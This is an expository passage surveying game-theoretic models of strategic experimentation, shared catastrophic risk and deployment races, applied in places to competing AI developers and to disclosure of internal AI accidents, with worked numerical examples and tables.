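In the opposite case, everyone can see who is using the technology but not how it turned out. *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2026) studies this case in a good-news model. Two players take turns either staying safe or paying for a trial. A trial may succeed if the technology is good and always fails if it is bad, so a single success proves that the technology is good. A player who has had a success keeps using the technology forever.

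If the technology is bad, players eventually give up, but the first theorem shows that in every Nash equilibrium they run at least as many trials before doing so as they would if results were public.

For example, suppose a trial costs 1, and a good technology pays 4 on half of its trials. Players value the next round half as much as the current one, and p, the probability that the technology is bad, starts at 0.5. A lone player stops once p exceeds 0.60, but two players who shared their gains would continue until it exceeded 0.69. One failed trial raises p to 0.67, so if results are public, the first failure ends the experiment. If results are private, the second player doesn't see that failure, still puts p at 0.5, and runs a trial too. The players then run two trials, which maximizes their joint benefit in this example.

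Secrecy about results also makes bluffing possible. A player whose trial failed can run another to make the rival suspect a success and run more trials, from which the bluffer then learns. Renault and colleagues calculate the belief above which a player would not run an extra trial even if it was certain to prompt one from the rival. In this example that belief is 0.62, so a player who has failed once, and whose belief is 0.67, doesn't bluff. For other values bluffing is tempting, and players have to randomize. In one such case they run one, two or three trials when two would be best.

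Players can run too many trials. In equilibria without randomization where nobody takes a return to the safe option as a sign of success, the paper's upper bound on the number of trials is twice the jointly best number, and players can come arbitrarily close to that bound. The lower bound is two trials below the jointly best number, so serious under-experimentation does not occur in these equilibria. However, they may not exist when players are very patient.

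### Private accidents

Renault and colleagues' result may not carry over to accidents. A developer that has had a conclusive accident has nothing more to learn and would normally stop. If use is visible, its rival would see it stop, guess why, and so learn most of what the developer was trying to hide. This inference requires developers to stop after such an accident. In Halac and Kremer (2016), managers learn privately about a project and may delay quitting because admitting failure would hurt their reputation. If developers behave like those managers, continued use is poor evidence that nothing went wrong.

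Two other models address whether harm should be public. In *Breaking Bad News* (Meyer-ter-Vehn and Board, 2026), people decide one after another whether to use a product that may be harmful. Full transparency is best for everybody when people learn only from harm. This is surprising because early users who see harm may not try the product, and later users then can't learn from them. Suppose Ruby goes first, Sven second and Tara third. If Ruby is harmed, Tara sees it and doesn't need Sven's experience. If Ruby is unharmed, Sven is more willing to try the product, which gives Tara evidence when she can use it. Meyer-ter-Vehn and Board find the reverse when people learn from good news. Ruby's lack of success would discourage Sven, so Tara would prefer that he not know about it. Partial transparency about harm can also hurt. If Sven can see Ruby's outcome but Tara can't, Tara may learn less than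 if Sven couldn't see it either.

People in that model don't have the option of waiting for others to go first. In *Dynamic Evidence Disclosure*, Knoepfle and Salmi (2024) let people choose when to invest, and still find that a planner should publish bad news at once, because it stops people from making the wrong investment. The planner should hold back good news until a set date. People who would invest anyway use good news only to decide when to invest, so the prospect of hearing it gives them a reason to wait.

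### An application to AI systems used only inside a company

None of these models is about AI. What follows applies their logic to AI but is not a result from the papers. A company that uses a new AI system only internally can keep its rivals from seeing how much it uses the system and what goes wrong.

If a company hides only how much it uses the technology internally, and serious accidents become public anyway, the situation resembles Bonatti and Hörner's model. The company that uses the technology most internally becomes the most confident. Its rivals and regulators remain worried, and each side may suspect the other of bad faith even though the disagreement comes from private experience. Publishing the amount of internal use, with no technical detail, would narrow the disagreement. In the example, B's belief after five quiet years would fall from 0.71 to 0.52 if it learned that A had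 been using the technology all along. The disclosure would also encourage B to start using it, which is welcome only if accidents don't mainly harm outsiders.

A company may instead announce that an AI system does much of its internal work while keeping the results to itself. If rivals don't know whether the system is useful, then by Renault and colleagues' reasoning they may take continued use as a sign of success and keep trying such systems for longer than they would if they could see the failures. If rivals don't know whether the system is dangerous, they may take continued use to mean that no serious accident has occurred. They should infer this only if they believe the company would have stopped after such an accident.

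Internal use may also hide both a company's risk-taking and its accidents. A quiet period then has a third possible explanation, which is that an accident happened and nobody reported it. Suppose B knows that A began five years ago and would have stopped after an accident, but can't see whether A is still going. If A would conceal half of all accidents, five quiet years lower B's belief from 0.75 to only 0.67, compared with 0.52 if every accident became public. Requiring companies to report internal accidents would therefore make the quiet years more informative as well. Companies can most easily conceal the small accidents that people survive, which are the ones rivals could learn from before a catastrophe.

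## When one player's catastrophe hits everyone

In Keller and Rady's model, a developer bears all the harm from its own accidents, but a catastrophe would also hurt its rivals. In *Intergenerational Experimentation and Catastrophic Risk*, Pitsuwan (2022) assumes that the gain from the risky technology is private but the harm is public. Players may then take too much risk, too little, or the right amount, depending on how patient they are and how long the damage lasts.

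Pitsuwan also replaces the lasting rivals with a chain of generations, each of which makes one decision.

### The game

Each generation lives for two periods, so one young and one old generation are alive at any time. The young generation decides whether to use the risky technology, which gives it a gain of s. The old generation makes no decision and gets none of the gain. If the technology is dangerous, each use causes a catastrophe with probability λ, which lowers the payoffs of the young and the old by 1 each. A harmless technology never causes a catastrophe. The safe option has a payoff of zero.

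Let a be 1 if a generation uses the technology and 0 if it doesn't, and let a′ and p′ be the next generation's choice and belief. The discount factor δ is the weight that players put on the next period relative to this one, so a higher δ means more patience. A generation's payoff is

(s − pλ)a − δ(1 − pλa)p′λa′.

The first term is the gain minus the expected harm from its own use. The second is the harm it expects in old age from its successor's use. This harm arises only if its own use hasn't caused a catastrophe, because a catastrophe proves the technology dangerous and the successor then stays safe. Pitsuwan assumes that λ is larger than s, which ensures that the successor stays safe in that case.

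After a use without a catastrophe, Bayes' rule gives

p′ = p(1 − λ) / (1 − pλ).

In the example below, s is 0.1 and λ is 0.4. One quiet use then lowers p from 0.20 to 0.13. The myopic cutoff, which leaves out the successor, is s/λ, or 0.25.

### Two reactions to a successor

Suppose δ is 0.8 and p is 0.20. Using the technology is then worth 0.1 − 0.08 = 0.02 to the young generation in its first period. But if its successor will use the technology only after seeing a quiet trial, a trial now adds an expected loss of 0.038 in old age. That loss outweighs the 0.02, so the generation does not use the technology. This wish to avoid encouraging the next player with a quiet trial is the cautious motive.

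Now suppose p is 0.30 and the successor will use the technology unless a catastrophe happens first. If the generation stays safe, it faces an expected loss of 0.096 in old age. Using the technology now loses 0.02 in the first period but cuts the expected loss in old age to 0.058, because if the technology is dangerous, the generation's own catastrophe may come first and stop the successor. The generation therefore does better to take the risk itself and collect the gain, which is called the preemptive motive.

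A generation that acts only once holds back because it fears what its own good result would encourage. This caution differs from free-riding, because such a generation can't wait for somebody else's result and use it later.

Both motives depend on what a generation expects of its successor, and several expectations can be self-fulfilling. Pitsuwan looks for Markov perfect equilibria in which every generation follows the same rule, and proves that the rule must be a cutoff belief. The highest possible cutoff is

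s / [λ(1 − δλ)],

and the lowest is the larger of

s / [λ(1 + δ(1 − λ))] and (s/λ)(1 − λ)/(1 − s).

Every cutoff between these limits is an equilibrium. The first two expressions come from the preemptive and cautious calculations above. The third, which is 0.17 in the example, is the belief after a single quiet use, starting from 0.25. If the common cutoff were below 0.17, a generation with p just under 0.25 could use the technology knowing that its successor would still be too worried to follow. That generation would have no reason for caution, so the low cutoff would not be an equilibrium.

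As with Keller and Rady's conclusive accidents, the cutoff only determines whether anyone starts. Once use begins, it stops only after a catastrophe.

### The planner's cutoff

To judge these equilibria, Pitsuwan imagines a planner who adds up the payoffs of all generations, discounted by the same δ. The planner compares two amounts. A harmless technology yields 0.1 in every period, which is worth 0.1/(1 − δ) in total. A dangerous one yields 0.1 per use but causes expected harm of 0.8, counting both the young and the old. That is a net loss of 0.7 per use until the catastrophe ends the experiment, or 0.7/(1 − 0.6δ) in total. The planner's cutoff is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. In general it is

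(s/λ) × (δλ + 1 − δ) / (δs + 2(1 − δ)).

| Discount factor | Gain if harmless | Loss if dangerous | Planner's cutoff | Equilibrium cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.19–0.31 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 1.35 | 0.27 | 0.17–0.37 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.52 | 0.40 | 0.17–0.39 |

At a discount factor of 0.5, the generations take too much risk in every equilibrium. When p is 0.18, for example, the young always use the technology, and the generations as a group would be better off if nobody had invented it. At 0.8, the planner's cutoff lies inside the range of equilibrium cutoffs, so selfish generations could behave exactly as the planner would want. At 0.9, they take too little risk in every equilibrium, although in the one with the most risk-taking, the cutoff is within 0.01 of the planner's.

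In this example, an efficient equilibrium exists when δ is between about 0.59 and 0.90. When generations are impatient, the outcome is inefficient mainly because the young ignore the harm to the old. With patient generations, the inefficiency arises because each generation counts only its own lifetime, while the planner also values what later generations would gain from learning that the technology is harmless.

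The players may not reach an efficient equilibrium even if one exists, because nothing in the model selects one cutoff from the range. Pitsuwan suggests that the myopic cutoff of 0.25 may be the most likely outcome, because it is an equilibrium at every discount factor. It is also the only equilibrium if everybody knows when the game will end. The last generation has no successor to encourage or forestall, so it uses the myopic cutoff. The generation before it then does best by using the same cutoff, and so on back to the first. With a cutoff of 0.25, players take too much risk when the discount factor δ is 0.5, slightly too little when it is 0.8, and far too little when it is 0.9.

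### Taking the shared harm away

Pitsuwan also solves the game without the payoff externality, so that a catastrophe hurts only the generation that causes it. The range of equilibria then shrinks to the myopic cutoff. Because a successor can no longer harm the generation before it, that generation has no reason for preemption or caution. The planner's cutoff rises to 0.32, 0.46 and 0.61 at the three discount factors, because each catastrophe has one victim instead of two. Generations therefore always take too little risk, which confirms that the excessive risk in the original game comes from the shared harm.

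Giving the victims of shared harm a say can overcorrect the problem. In one version of the model, the young and the old vote on the technology with equal power, and every equilibrium involves too little risk at every discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.5, the equilibrium cutoffs range from 0.11 to 0.14, below the planner's 0.17. The voters count all of the present harm but still ignore the value of information to people not yet born. An efficient equilibrium exists at that discount factor if the young have two-thirds of the power.

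Risk aversion has a milder effect. It acts like a smaller private gain combined with a higher discount factor, so it discourages use of the technology but leaves a range of equilibria.

### When the next player is more careless, or less

In the main model, every generation has the same λ. An appendix lets λ differ between two players who move one after the other, without discounting. This is closer to a race in which one developer is more careful than the next, and it makes both motives easier to see.

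Suppose p is 0.5 and s is again 0.1. If the technology is dangerous, the first player's use causes a catastrophe with probability 0.15, and the second player's with probability 0.21. The first player would gain from full use if it were alone. The second is just too worried to start, but would change its mind if the first used the technology fully without a catastrophe. Players in this version can also use the technology partially. The first player's best choice is about 61 percent of full use, because any more could persuade the second, more careless player to start.

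Now suppose the first player's probability of causing a catastrophe is 0.22 and the second's is 0.15. The second player will go ahead in any case. The first would stay safe if it were alone, since its expected harm of 0.11 exceeds its gain of 0.1. But because it faces the second player's risk anyway, it goes ahead too, and the more accident-prone player preempts the safer one. If the first player's probability were 0.30, the extra danger would be too large and it would stay safe.

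### Damage that lasts

In the main model, the planner's cutoff approaches 1 as δ approaches 1, so a planner who cared about all generations equally would try the technology even when it was almost certainly dangerous. This is the model's strangest feature, because one might expect such a planner to be the most careful.

The explanation is in the table. When the discount factor rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the gain from a harmless technology grows fivefold, because a patient planner values all the later generations that will enjoy it. The loss from a dangerous one grows by only about half, because a catastrophe lowers the payoff of each person alive by 1 for a single period, and everyone then knows to stop. If the damage is temporary, even learning through a catastrophe is a fairly small loss for a planner who looks far enough ahead.

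Pitsuwan relaxes this assumption near the end of the paper. If the damage is permanent, every later generation pays for it too, and the planner's cutoff becomes

(s/λ) × (δλ + 1 − δ) / (δs + 2).

A generation's own incentives also change, because a catastrophe in its youth now hurts it again in old age. The next table applies Pitsuwan's formulas to the same example.

| Discount factor | Gain if harmless | Loss if dangerous | Planner's cutoff | Equilibrium cutoffs |
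|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.14 | 0.085 | 0.14–0.19 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 7.50 | 0.063 | 0.11–0.17 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 17.17 | 0.055 | 0.10–0.16 |

Patience now makes the planner more careful, because as δ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the loss grows eightfold and the gain only fivefold. In the limit of perfect patience, the planner's cutoff is about 0.05 instead of 1. Players take too much risk in every equilibrium in the table, which reverses the earlier finding that they take too little at δ = 0.9. Even the most cautious generations there start at almost twice the planner's cutoff.

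This can happen even if the damage isn't permanent. At a discount factor of 0.9, players take too little risk in every equilibrium if the damage lasts for three periods or fewer. If it lasts for four to six periods, an efficient equilibrium exists. If it lasts for seven or more, players take too much risk in every equilibrium. A period in this model is half a lifetime, but more generally, whether a race involves too much experimentation depends on how long the damage would last.

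The result about voting also fails when damage is permanent. If the young and the old had equal power, the equilibrium cutoffs at a discount factor of 0.9 would range from 0.07 to 0.10, still above the planner's 0.055, because nobody votes on behalf of people harmed later.

Some preemption survives when damage lasts. Pitsuwan concludes that none does, because the highest equilibrium cutoff is then below 0.25, but 0.25 is the cutoff of a player that ignores the second period of damage. A player that counted both periods of its own damage, and expected nobody to follow, would stop at 0.13 when δ is 0.9, which is below the highest equilibrium cutoff of 0.16.

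### Developers who stay in the race

A generation acts once, and after that only its successor's choice can harm it. An AI developer that survives its first risky step can take another, so it benefits later from learning that the technology is harmless. Pitsuwan doesn't solve that case, but the same payoffs can be applied to two long-lived developers who take turns deciding whether to use the technology. Each gains 0.1 whenever it uses the technology, and each loses 1 in a catastrophe, whoever causes it. The planner's problem is unchanged, since every period still has one user and two potential victims. The ranges below are for equilibria in which both developers follow the same cutoff.

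| Discount factor | Planner, temporary damage | Two lasting developers | Planner, permanent damage | Two lasting developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.22–0.34 | 0.085 | 0.114–0.173 |
| 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.30–0.58 | 0.063 | 0.070–0.127 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.42–0.87 | 0.055 | 0.058–0.111 |

In every equilibrium, players now take too much risk, even when the damage is temporary. Patient generations experimented too little because their lives were short.

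The most cautious equilibrium is close to the planner's choice because each developer receives about half of the future gains and suffers half of the harm. Developers still go slightly further than the planner would, because the one whose turn it is collects the first gain.

At the other end, preemption is much stronger than among generations. With temporary damage and a discount factor of 0.9, developers may go ahead even when they put the probability of danger at 0.87. If a developer expects its rival to continue regardless, skipping a turn gives up a gain of 0.1 and hardly makes it safer, because it remains exposed to all of the rival's later attempts. Both developers would be far better off in the cautious equilibrium, but neither can get there by changing only its own behavior.

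### Moving at the same time

Taking turns is still an artificial rule, since real developers can take risks at the same time. *Threatening thresholds?* (Diekert, 2017) studies players who act simultaneously. They share a natural resource, such as a freshwater reservoir that seawater will ruin if the water level falls too low. Each player decides how far to go beyond the level of use that has proved safe, without knowing where the danger point is. Crossing it permanently destroys the resource for everyone.

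Suppose total use can range from 0 to 1, the danger point is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, and use up to 0.3 has proved safe. Players value each unit of water equally and have a discount factor of 0.9. A single owner would expand total use to 0.54, with a 34 percent chance of ruining the reservoir. Diekert's conditions imply that two rivals would expand it to 0.58, with a 40 percent chance, and five rivals to 0.69, with a 56 percent chance. Rivals expand use further because each keeps all of its own extra water in the first period but bears only a share of the later loss. As in Pitsuwan's game, there is also a much worse equilibrium, in which each player takes as much as it can because that is its best reply when everyone else is about to drain the reservoir.

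In this model, a quiet trial shows that the new level is safe, but not whether the next step would be. Players therefore take at most one step and then stop, so a player has no reason to fear that its own success will encourage others to go further. The motive for caution in Pitsuwan's model depends on the technology being either dangerous or harmless as a whole, so that one quiet use makes all later uses look safer.

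Fudenberg and Koh also let two firms move at the same time, with a known hazard. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β, and safety research advances at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. In one case, the hazard is constant whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research. Two firms moving together then do better by racing if the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit growth each gets from racing. But a firm whose rival will race anyway gains by slowing down only if the hazard is above (1 − g)α, because it gives up its own progress while its rival's continues. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, racing and restraint are both equilibria when the hazard is between 0.5 and 1. Cautious and preemptive cutoffs coexist in Pitsuwan's game in much the same way.

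In Fudenberg and Koh's model, patience favors restraint if the hazard grows as the firms pull further ahead of safety research, because a patient firm gives more weight to the greater danger later in the race. A disaster in this model ends both firms' profits permanently, so the result agrees with Pitsuwan's result for lasting damage and not with the one for temporary damage. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a system, because it can build up a lead before its rival reacts. At intermediate hazards, restraint survives only if this delay is short enough.

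### Overtaking

Pitsuwan's players are identical generations that move in a fixed order, so the model can't represent one player falling behind or catching up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), states decide whether to deploy a technology before they have learned how to limit its risks, and a state that is behind can catch up. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state behind is not very capable, that state doesn't deploy the risky technology unless it catches up. A capable and very hostile state that is behind may instead cut corners to get ahead, and in that case the shared risk falls if it catches up.

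### Does a bigger catastrophe deter anyone?

In Pitsuwan's game, players take too much risk because the harm is shared, but they take less when the harm is larger. Multiplying the damage by ten has the same effect on behavior as dividing the private gain by ten. At a discount factor of 0.8, the tenfold increase in damage lowers the range of equilibrium cutoffs from 0.17–0.37 to about 0.017–0.037.

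Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion for a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. A catastrophe equally harms the developer that deploys first and the one that waits. The harm therefore cancels out when a developer compares the two positions, and its size does not affect when developers deploy.

The two papers differ over whether holding back makes a catastrophe less likely. In Tan's race, waiting gives no protection because the rival deploys anyway. In Pitsuwan's game, a player that holds back always removes one chance of disaster, and in a cautious equilibrium it removes later chances too, because its successor also stays safe. The preemptive equilibria are more like Tan's race, especially when a dangerous technology is likely to fail at once. If λ were 1 and the damage temporary, a generation with a discount factor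 of 0.8 that expected its successor to use the technology might use it up to p = 0.50, five times the myopic cutoff of 0.10.

Tan also argues that smaller disasters would not slow the race, because the prize for winning would remain. Pitsuwan's players always stop after a catastrophe, but only because the model assumes that λ is larger than s. If a player's private gain from one more use exceeded its own expected harm, even proof of danger would not stop it.

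## Two AI developers deciding whether to deploy or let the other go first

Choi and colleagues combine the information externality and the payoff externality in one model. Both developers may rush, both may wait, or one may go ahead alone, depending on the danger, the quality of testing and the advantage of being first.

### The game and its payoffs

Each of two developers has a new AI system, which is dangerous with probability p. The game lasts two periods. A developer can deploy in the first period, or spend that period testing and decide in the second. A dangerous system always causes a catastrophe in the period its developer deploys it, so if a developer deploys in the first period, both developers know by the end of that period whether its system is safe. The developer of a dangerous system then withdraws it and suffers no further loss.

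A developer that waits runs a private test, which catches a dangerous system with probability β and never condemns a safe one.

A safe system with the whole market earns 1 per period, and a dangerous one costs its developer a liability of L. If both developers are in the market, each gets half the earnings or half the liability, except that a developer that deployed a safe system first keeps a share k of the market, more than half, when the other joins later. Choi and colleagues suggest that being first might be an advantage because users' data improve the system, a better system speeds up research on the next one, and customers find it costly to switch. The second period has a weight of δ relative to the first.

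Developers build their systems in similar ways, so the two may share a flaw. The correlation ρ runs from 0, when the risks are independent, to 1, when both systems are safe or both are dangerous. It determines three probabilities:

- Both systems are safe: a = (1 − p)² + ρp(1 − p).
- A developer's own system is safe and its rival's is dangerous: b = (1 − ρ)p(1 − p).
- Both systems are dangerous: c = p² + ρp(1 − p).

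If tests are good enough to make a clean result worth acting on, a developer's expected payoffs are as follows.

| First-period choices | Symbol | Developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both deploy | DD | a(1 + δ)/2 + b(1/2 + δ) − pL/2 |
| It deploys, rival waits | DW | a(1 + δk) + b[1 + δβ + δ(1 − β)k] − pL |
| It waits, rival deploys | WD | δ(1 − k)[a − b(1 − β)L] + δ × max{0, b − c(1 − β)L} |
| Both wait | WW | δ{a/2 + b[β + (1 − β)(1 − L)/2] − c(1 − β²)L/2} |

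The "max" term in WD covers the case in which the rival's system has caused a catastrophe. The developer that waited then has the market to itself, but even after a clean test, it deploys only if it still expects a profit.

Both developers deploy early in equilibrium if each does better by deploying than by waiting when the other deploys (DD > WD). Both wait if each does better by waiting than by deploying when the other waits (WW > DW). Exactly one deploys if each does better by deploying when the other waits (DW > WW) and by waiting when the other deploys (WD > DD).

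Choi and colleagues focus on systems that would lose money on average if deployed untested for one period, meaning p is above 1/(1 + L). Below that limit, both developers deploy immediately, which also earns them the most together. The examples here set L and δ to 1, so the limit is 0.5. A liability of 1 equals one period's profit, which is small for a catastrophe. If L were 9, the limit would be 0.1.

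### How a larger market share turns waiting into rushing

In every row below, p is 0.55, the correlation is 0.5 and tests catch 95 percent of dangerous systems. Only k, the share that the first developer keeps, changes.

| k | Both wait (WW) | Deploys alone (DW) | Waits while rival deploys (WD) | Both deploy (DD) | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.260 | 0.200 | 0.246 | 0.237 | Both wait |
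| 0.65 | 0.260 | 0.234 | 0.214 | 0.237 | Either |
| 0.80 | 0.260 | 0.284 | 0.166 | 0.237 | Both deploy |

When k is 0.80, each developer does better by deploying, whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. The race lowers each developer's expected profit by only 0.023, or 9 percent, but it raises the chance that at least one system causes a catastrophe from 5 percent to 67 percent.

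When k is between 0.58 and 0.73, each developer will do what it expects its rival to do, so both waiting and both deploying are equilibria. If both deploy, Choi and colleagues call it a race driven by fear of missing out, because neither would have started it alone.

In this example, a rival's deployment makes early deployment more attractive mainly because it halves the expected first-period loss, from 0.10 to 0.05. The halving follows from the assumption that liability is proportional to market share, which is doubtful for a catastrophe. If every developer of a dangerous system had to pay the full L, both would wait when k is 0.65, and only one would deploy when k is 0.80. The race driven by fear is therefore one of the paper's less secure results.

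### When tests are perfect

If tests catch every dangerous system, a developer learns nothing from deploying early that it wouldn't learn by waiting. The two developers then earn the most together if both wait, so the only mistake competition can cause is deploying too early.

A developer weighs the loss from deploying untested for one period, pL − (1 − p), against the gain from being first, δa(k − 1/2). If the gain exceeds the loss, both developers deploy. If the gain is between half the loss and the whole loss, both deploying and both waiting are equilibria, and a race driven by fear is possible. If the gain is less than half the loss, both wait.

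The gain from deploying first is proportional to a, the probability that both systems are safe, because being first matters only if the rival enters later. A rival with a dangerous system will discover the flaw and stay out, so the other developer gets the whole market whether or not it deployed first. Correlation between the safety of the two systems raises a, and so makes a rush to deploy more likely.

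Correlation between the two systems' risks can be enough to make both developers deploy. With p at 0.55 and k at 0.73, the loss is 0.10. If the risks are independent, both systems are safe with probability 0.20 and the gain from being first is 0.047, which is less than the loss, so both developers wait. If the risks are perfectly correlated, the probability that both are safe rises to 0.45 and the gain to 0.104, so both deploy.

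### When one deployment settles the question for both

Now suppose that the risks are perfectly correlated but tests are imperfect. One developer's deployment then tells the other everything, and waiting for that result becomes attractive. With L and δ at 1, three cutoff beliefs describe the outcome:

- A developer will deploy alongside its rival if p is below 2k/(2k + 1).
- It will deploy alone if p is below (2k + 1)/(2k + 2 + β²).
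- Early deployment maximizes the pair's joint profit if p is below 1/(1 + β²).

All three coincide when β, the share of dangerous systems that a test catches, equals 1/√(2k). The developers may rush if their tests are better than that, and may deploy too little if their tests are worse. The threshold is 79 percent when k is 0.80 and 95 percent when k is 0.55.

For example, suppose p is 0.60, k is 0.55 and tests catch 75 percent of dangerous systems. Each developer expects a payoff of 0.07 if both wait and 0.10 if both deploy. If only one deploys, it expects 0.02, while its rival expects 0.18 from watching. So both wait, although a single deployment would inform them both.

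A larger first-mover advantage solves this problem for the developers. If k is 0.90, watching is worth 0.04 and deploying alone is worth 0.16, so both deploy and earn 0.10 each. Outsiders may still prefer that the developers wait, because with these numbers the probability of a catastrophe is 0.60 if they deploy early and 0.26 if they wait.

### From a rush to too little deployment

Choi and colleagues find that the kind of distortion depends on p and k when correlations are intermediate and tests are imperfect. For this result, they assume that the developers settle on the outcome they both prefer when both outcomes are equilibria.

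| k | Values of p at which a rush can happen | Values of p at which too little deployment can happen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.50–0.52 | 0.52–0.73 |
| 0.65 | 0.50–0.57 | 0.57–0.73 |
| 0.80 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.62–0.73 |
| 0.95 | 0.50–0.66 | 0.66–0.73 |

When p is just above one half, the expected loss from deploying early is small, and a modest market advantage is enough to cause a rush. As p rises, the expected loss grows and the advantage shrinks, because both systems are less likely to be safe. The main remaining benefit is information, which each developer would like the other to provide. Above 0.73, deploying early is worse than waiting even for the two developers combined, so they wait and there is no distortion.

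The ranges show what can happen for some test quality and some correlation, not how one pair of developers behaves as it grows more worried. Under perfect correlation, a pair with a fixed k and a fixed test can rush at some beliefs or deploy too little at some beliefs, but the same pair can't do both. A race driven by fear can also occur outside the first range, for instance at p = 0.55 and k = 0.60.

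Better tests have no simple effect because they reduce both a developer's own incentive to deploy early and the joint benefit from doing so. Suppose the risks are perfectly correlated, with p = 0.55 and k = 0.65. If tests catch less than 90 percent of dangerous systems, both developers deploy, and that is best for them jointly. Between 90 and 94 percent, both deploy even though they would both gain by waiting. Above 94 percent, waiting is also an equilibrium, and a developer would rush only for fear that the other will deploy. Improving tests from 85 to 92 percent therefore creates a race to the bottom even though both developers deploy in either case, because they would now do better jointly by waiting.

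### Would a rival's catastrophe change anything?

As in Rosenberg and colleagues' model, a developer has a reason to wait for its rival's result only if that result could change its own decision. In the first example, where p starts at 0.55, a clean test lowers a developer's belief to 0.06. The belief then falls to 0.02 if the rival's system also proves safe, or rises to 0.15 if it causes a catastrophe. Both values are far below the break-even point of 0.50, so the developer deploys in either case.

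So a developer that trusts its test deploys even after seeing a rival's similar system cause a catastrophe. It would hold back only if the correlation were above 0.89. That threshold would fall to 0.56 if its test caught 75 percent of dangerous systems. Overconfidence in tests is especially harmful because it also leads developers to ignore each other's accidents.

Drug companies react to each other's failures. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, studied projects in mid-stage clinical trials between 1997 and 2014. Companies abandoned projects at more than twice the usual rate after a rival's drug failed in the same market with the same technology. The failure removed a competitor, but companies gave more weight to what it suggested about their own projects. When the failed drug used the same technology in a different market, the rate rose by 18 percent. Failures in the same market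 with a different technology had no effect on average. Krieger also notes that patents, long development times and expensive trials give companies very little reason to wait for a rival's result. They continue developing their own drugs until the result arrives, then take it into account.

The evidence on correlation between AI models comes from ordinary mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 350 models and reports that on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 percent of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Some of that correlation would exist even between forecasters with nothing in common, because a surprising event makes them all wrong in the same direction.

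*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrects for chance agreement, including every model's tendency to pick certain wrong answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure averaged 0.17 among the pairs of models whose writing was most alike and 0.09 among the least alike. Rival systems therefore share weaknesses, but how much varies by pair and depends heavily on the measure. Because ρ concerns whether two systems are both capable of causing a catastrophe, none of these numbers can stand in for it.

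### Welfare and policy

Choi and colleagues first ask under what conditions a single developer would deploy at the socially best time. Let D be the total harm from a catastrophe and C the benefit of a safe system to consumers, for each 1 the developer earns. The developer chooses the socially best time if L equals D/(1 + C). If consumers gain as much as the developer does, it should pay for half the harm, since it receives half the benefit.

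With two developers, the same liability rule aligns their joint profit with social welfare, but it doesn't stop them from racing. If D is large and the two periods have similar weight, social welfare is highest when both developers wait. In the first example, expected harm is 0.55D if both deploy early and 0.048D, in the second period, if both wait. The second period would need more than eleven times the weight of the first for waiting to be the more harmful choice.

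Choi and colleagues suggest discouraging the race itself by reducing the first-mover advantage, for instance by supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They also want academic researchers to have more access to computing power and data, so that developers' methods become less alike. These aims can conflict, because open-weight models may lower k but raise ρ if many developers build on the same one. Choi and colleagues also see a case for direct risk-based regulation, such as the EU's AI Act, because a race driven by fear can happen under such a wide range of conditions.

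How much policy is needed depends on k, which nobody has measured. A Lawfare article argues that being first isn't worth much, because competitors quickly copy AI advances and AI products have few of the network effects that would keep a leader dominant. If so, k is close to one half, and the range in which a rush can happen almost disappears, except in races driven by fear.

### If withdrawal doesn't end the harm

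The model assumes that a developer can withdraw a dangerous system after one period and that the harm then stops. Choi and colleagues note that, in the single-developer version, early deployment has no information value if the system cannot be withdrawn. With two developers, the one that waited can still use what the other's deployment reveals, so irreversibility strengthens the incentive to let the other go first.

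In the first example, with k at 0.80, the rush is sensitive to this assumption. Suppose that a catastrophe in the first period also costs the developer responsible some fraction of L in the second, through repairs or lawsuits. If that fraction is above 4 percent, a developer no longer gains by deploying alone, so both waiting becomes an equilibrium. Above 26 percent, both deploying is no longer an equilibrium.

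Racing hurts the developers more if a catastrophe in the first period closes the market to both, perhaps because governments ban the technology. Both still deploy when k is 0.80, and each expects 0.113, compared with 0.260 if both waited. That difference is more than six times as large as before. But a developer that waits while its rival deploys expects only 0.064, because a catastrophe would close its market too. As in Tan's race, a shared loss does little to deter a developer that can't avoid it by waiting.

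Withdrawal also comes in time only because a dangerous system always causes visible harm in its first period of use. If the danger could stay hidden for longer, the first developer might have most of the market before anyone learned of it, and its rival would learn less from watching.

### When the winner takes everything

If the first developer to deploy keeps the whole market and the risks are perfectly correlated, a developer that waits earns nothing if its rival succeeds. In Choi, Jeon and Menicucci's model, developers then never deploy too little. *Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) studies this limiting case in continuous time with any number of firms.

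All the firms are considering the same project, which is either good or bad. Each firm runs its own tests while it waits to invest. Only a bad project can fail these tests, and it eventually will. Investing costs I, and only the first firm to invest in a good project earns 1. A firm that invests first breaks even if it thinks the probability that the project is bad is 1 − I.

Suppose there are two firms, p starts at 0.50 and I is 0.70, so investing breaks even when p is 0.30. A bad project fails each firm's tests at a rate of 0.8 a year. If failures are public, p falls to 0.30 after 0.53 years without a failure, and both firms try to invest immediately. If they waited for better odds, each would gain by investing slightly before the other, so they invest at the break-even point and their expected profit is zero.

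If failures are private, a firm must also consider why its rival hasn't invested yet. The rival may have found a failure and quietly given up, so being first is partly a bad sign. Bobtcheff and colleagues call this a winner's curse, and it makes firms wait for more evidence of their own. In the example, neither firm invests before 1.06 years. After that, they choose their dates at random, much as in Bonatti and Hörner's model, and their expected profit is again zero.

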